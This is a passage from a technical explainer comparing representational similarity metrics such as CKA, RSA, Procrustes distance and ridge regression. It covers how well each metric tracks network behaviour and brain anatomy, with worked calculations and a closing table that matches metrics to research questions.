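| Jaccard similarity | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Linear regression | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| PWCCA | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

No measure correlated above 0.42 with accuracy differences in these examples. Preprocessing mattered as much as the choice of measure family. When representations were not scaled to the same overall size, the Procrustes correlation for graphs dropped from 0.63 to −0.18. But the unscaled version was much better at separating language models trained on correct labels from those trained on random ones, so neither version is always better.

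Klabunde and colleagues ran a test that is relevant to the single-pixel confound that misled RSA. They trained networks on data with shortcuts that predicted the label to varying degrees, then compared the networks on inputs with random shortcuts. In the image example, both CKA and RSA perfectly separated the networks by training group. So the metrics could detect that networks relied on different features, as long as those features were not correlated in the stimuli.

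The known answers are not fully certain because, as Klabunde and colleagues acknowledge, a researcher controls the training data but not what each network learns from it. They also tested mostly final hidden layers, and a metric's rank in their benchmark depends on which six tests they included.

### Scores against behaviour

In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) compared eight similarity metrics with the behaviour of 19 vision models. They trained a linear classifier on each model's activations for 20 image sets, including silhouettes, faces and flowers. They measured how similarly the classifiers behaved, for instance whether they failed on the same images or confused the same categories.

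The behavioural measures agreed well with one another (an average correlation of 0.85), but the representational metrics did not (0.58). Procrustes distance matched behaviour best.

| Metric | Correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 0.66 |
| RSA | 0.53 |
| Linear predictivity (ridge regression) | 0.30 |
| CCA | 0.22 |

Bo and colleagues conclude that metrics that preserve the overall geometry are better guides to function. Ridge regression's low score is a problem for neuroscience, where it is a standard way to compare models with brains. They suggest that the method is too flexible, since it can predict an untrained network's activations well from a trained network's.

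However, the collection included untrained networks, and these behave very differently from trained ones. A metric could do well by detecting training and nothing else. Bo and colleagues report how well each metric separates the two groups as d′, the gap between the average scores of same-group and mixed pairs, in units of their spread. If p is the share of mixed pairs, and the metric and the behavioural measure agree about nothing except this gap, their correlation is

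$$r=\frac{p(1-p)\,d'_1d'_2}{\sqrt{\big(1+p(1-p)d_1'^2\big)\big(1+p(1-p)d_2'^2\big)}}$$

If each of the four randomised architectures had one untrained version, p is 60/171, or 0.35. Procrustes distance had a d′ of 3.73, linear predictivity 0.55, and the weakest behavioural measure 1.68. The formula then gives a correlation with that behavioural measure of about 0.55 for Procrustes distance and 0.16 for linear predictivity, so the gap between trained and untrained networks could account for most of Procrustes distance's lead. This calculation is rough, but the ReSi results point the same way. Among image networks that differed only in their random start, Procrustes distance scored 0.24 and linear regression 0.21.

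*Contravariance Theory* makes a similar objection and predicts that, among networks that all perform a hard task well, ridge regression will track behaviour better than RSA or CKA. The paper does not test this prediction. The ReSi examples offer little support so far, since linear regression did worse than CKA in all three columns. However, they used plain rather than ridge regression, and their networks may not meet the theory's conditions.

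Judging metrics by linear classifiers is also somewhat circular. Bo and colleagues note that a different behavioural readout, such as one that uses only a few units, could change the ranking. Such a readout would probably favour metrics that match individual units.

### Would the right model win?

Han, Poggio and Cheung asked about brain comparisons in the title of a 2023 paper, "If we got it right, would we know?" One way to find out is to use a network in place of the brain, so that the correct model is known and can be included among the candidates.

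A calculation in *Contravariance Theory* shows how the correct model could lose. Suppose a layer has K patches of units, each contributing its own, equally strong pattern of similarities among the stimuli, with no overlap between the patterns. If the electrodes all sit in one patch, the cosine between the geometry of the full layer and that of the recording is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt K}$$

With four patches, the correct model scores 0.5 against a recording of itself. A wrong model that contains only the recorded patch's features would score 1. More electrodes in the same patch wouldn't help. Ridge regression would predict the recording perfectly from the full layer, but it would also give a perfect score to any other model containing those features, so it couldn't identify the correct model either.

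Metrics can also be tested against anatomy, where the answer is known. Acosta, Conwell and colleagues judged metrics by how well they reflect cortical anatomy across individuals. First-order metrics, which compare responses directly instead of tables of distances, did best. For behaviour, however, CKA and RSA beat linear predictivity. The two results needn't conflict, because a metric can be useful for matching the same brain area in two people without being useful for identifying which networks make the same mistakes.

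*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also argues for fitted mappings, on the grounds that a good mechanistic model should predict the firing rates of typical subjects. It proposes comparing a model with a brain in the same way as two brains. On this view, differences between animals, rather than behaviour, set the standard for a metric.

### When function and representation come apart

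Tests against behaviour assume that networks with different behaviour have different representations, and often the reverse. Both assumptions have exceptions.

Networks can do the same thing with different representations. For example, rescaling a ReLU unit and compensating in the next layer changes the representation but leaves the network's output exactly the same. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* cites work by Maheswaranathan and colleagues, in which recurrent networks of different architectures solved a task with similar dynamics but different geometry, and by Lampinen and colleagues, who found that the order in which a network learns several tasks can affect its geometry. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) treat this as a reason to compare representations, since matching behaviour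 doesn't show that a model works like a brain.

Networks can also use the same representation differently. If one copy of system A from the cats and vans example outputs whether the picture shows a cat, and another outputs whether it is white, every similarity metric gives them a perfect score, but their outputs agree on only two of the four pictures. Bo and colleagues avoid this problem by fitting the same kind of classifier to every model, but their "behaviour" is then what a linear classifier could do with the activations, which may not be what the model does with them. ReSi uses the networks' own predictions, so some of the differences it tests metrics on may arise in the output layer, after the representation.

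Cloos and colleagues showed with optimised noise that high scores can also hide a loss of information, even when the readout is fair. So a weak correlation with behaviour doesn't by itself make a metric bad. That depends on whether the researcher wanted to know about the behaviour or about how the network produces it.

### What a score implies for a decoder

One way to connect representation to function is to ask what information two representations share. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) defines two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ of an input X as similar when neither contains anything about X that the other lacks:

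$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$$

where I is the conditional mutual information, the amount one variable reveals about another beyond what a third already does. Taken literally, this is a lenient standard. On a fixed set of stimuli without noise, any two representations that give every stimulus its own pattern satisfy it, however scrambled one of them is. For most purposes it matters how easily something downstream could extract the information.

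*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* makes this precise for linear decoders. Let z be a list of target values, one per stimulus, such as +1 for cats and −1 for vans. A decoder picks weights w that make its output Xw agree with z, subject to a penalty:

$$\max_w\ \frac1n z^\top Xw-\frac12 w^\top Gw$$

The best decoder's output is $\frac1n XG^{-1}X^\top z$. We can compute the same output for Y and average the agreement between the two over many targets. If G is the identity matrix, which penalises large weights, the normalised average is linear CKA. If G is the covariance of the units, which penalises large outputs, the normalised average is the mean squared canonical correlation, at least when the two systems have the same number of units.

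This explains the scores of the cats and vans. With a penalty on weights, the decoders give outputs of the following strengths.

| Target | Output from A | Output from B |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of object | 4 | 1 |
| Colour | 1 | 4 |

The CKA is the normalised agreement, (4 × 1 + 1 × 4)/(√17 × √17) = 8/17, or 0.47. It is below 1 because a decoder with limited weights would recover kind more strongly from A and colour more strongly from B. With a penalty on outputs instead, all four strengths become 1, and so does the score.

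The result assumes that the targets are uncorrelated between stimuli, so an arbitrary labelling of the pictures counts as much as a useful one. Real tasks involve a narrower set of targets. If kind were the only target that mattered, the two outputs would differ only in strength, and the normalised agreement would be 1. A researcher studying a particular task can put that task's targets into the formula instead of averaging over all targets.

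The paper shows that a small Procrustes distance implies similar decoding, but the converse holds only for representations with a low participation ratio. Two high-dimensional systems can therefore support similar decoding even when the Procrustes distance between them is large.

### Identical computations with a CKA near zero

*Contravariance Theory* gives an extreme case of disagreement between metrics. Suppose network A has M copies of a kind unit and one colour unit, while network B has one kind unit and M colour units, with equal variance in every unit. Each network divides the outgoing weights of the copied unit by M. The two networks then compute exactly the same function, and a linear map carries one hidden layer exactly onto the other, but

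$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1}$$

This is 0.80 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. With four copies it is 0.47, the same as for the cats and vans, because four copies of a unit have the same effect as quadrupling its variance. Copying units can also keep RSA below 1 even when the linear map fits exactly.

The paper's theorems about hard tasks and networks with no spare units show that the two networks have the same features, but the networks can still differ in how strongly, or how many times, they represent each one. The paper corrects for these differences by counting each distinct feature once and scaling its responses to unit length. Under the theorems' conditions, exactly matched networks then get a corrected CKA and RSA of 1.

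This correction requires knowing which units are redundant, and it can't restore a feature that the electrodes missed. It also discards how strongly a network represents each feature, which Kornblith and colleagues considered meaningful. More importantly, the authors leave open whether brains or large networks come close to having no spare units. They suggest that searching for the right metric is "a bit moot", but that is true only when their conditions are met, and the metrics disagree on the networks people compare now.

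In the other direction, a CKA very close to 1 does guarantee a good fit. The paper bounds the error that remains after rotating and uniformly scaling one representation to fit the other. In terms of the participation ratio γ of the second system, the bound becomes

$$\text{share of variance unexplained}\le\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})}{\gamma}}$$

where r is at most the two systems' combined number of units. For two layers of 100 units and γ = 50, a CKA of 0.99 guarantees that at most 28 percent of the variance is unexplained, but a CKA of 0.95 allows up to 63 percent. With 1,000 units each, even 0.99 allows 89 percent. The true error may be much smaller, but the guarantee is too loose to rescue the scores that most studies report.

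### Which metric for which question

Procrustes distance has the best record across these tests, but its lead depends on which networks are tested and how success is defined. A choice of metric is easier to defend if it is based on the research question.

| Question | Metric | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Do the systems have the same geometry? | Angular Procrustes distance | Unrelated systems look similar when stimuli are few |
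| | Debiased linear CKA | A few strong directions or groups of stimuli can decide the score |
| | RSA | The result depends heavily on the choice of distance |
| Can a linear decoder extract the same information? | Linear prediction in both directions, on held-out stimuli | Flexible enough to match very different networks |
| | CCA | Reaches 1 by chance when units approach the number of stimuli |
| Do stimuli have the same neighbours? | Mutual kNN | Depends on k and the number of stimuli, and ignores how far away the neighbours are |
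| Do individual units respond alike? | Soft matching distance | Treats a rotated copy as different, even if a decoder could use it equally well |
| Do the systems behave alike? | Direct comparison of outputs and errors | Can't distinguish different internal routes to the same answer |
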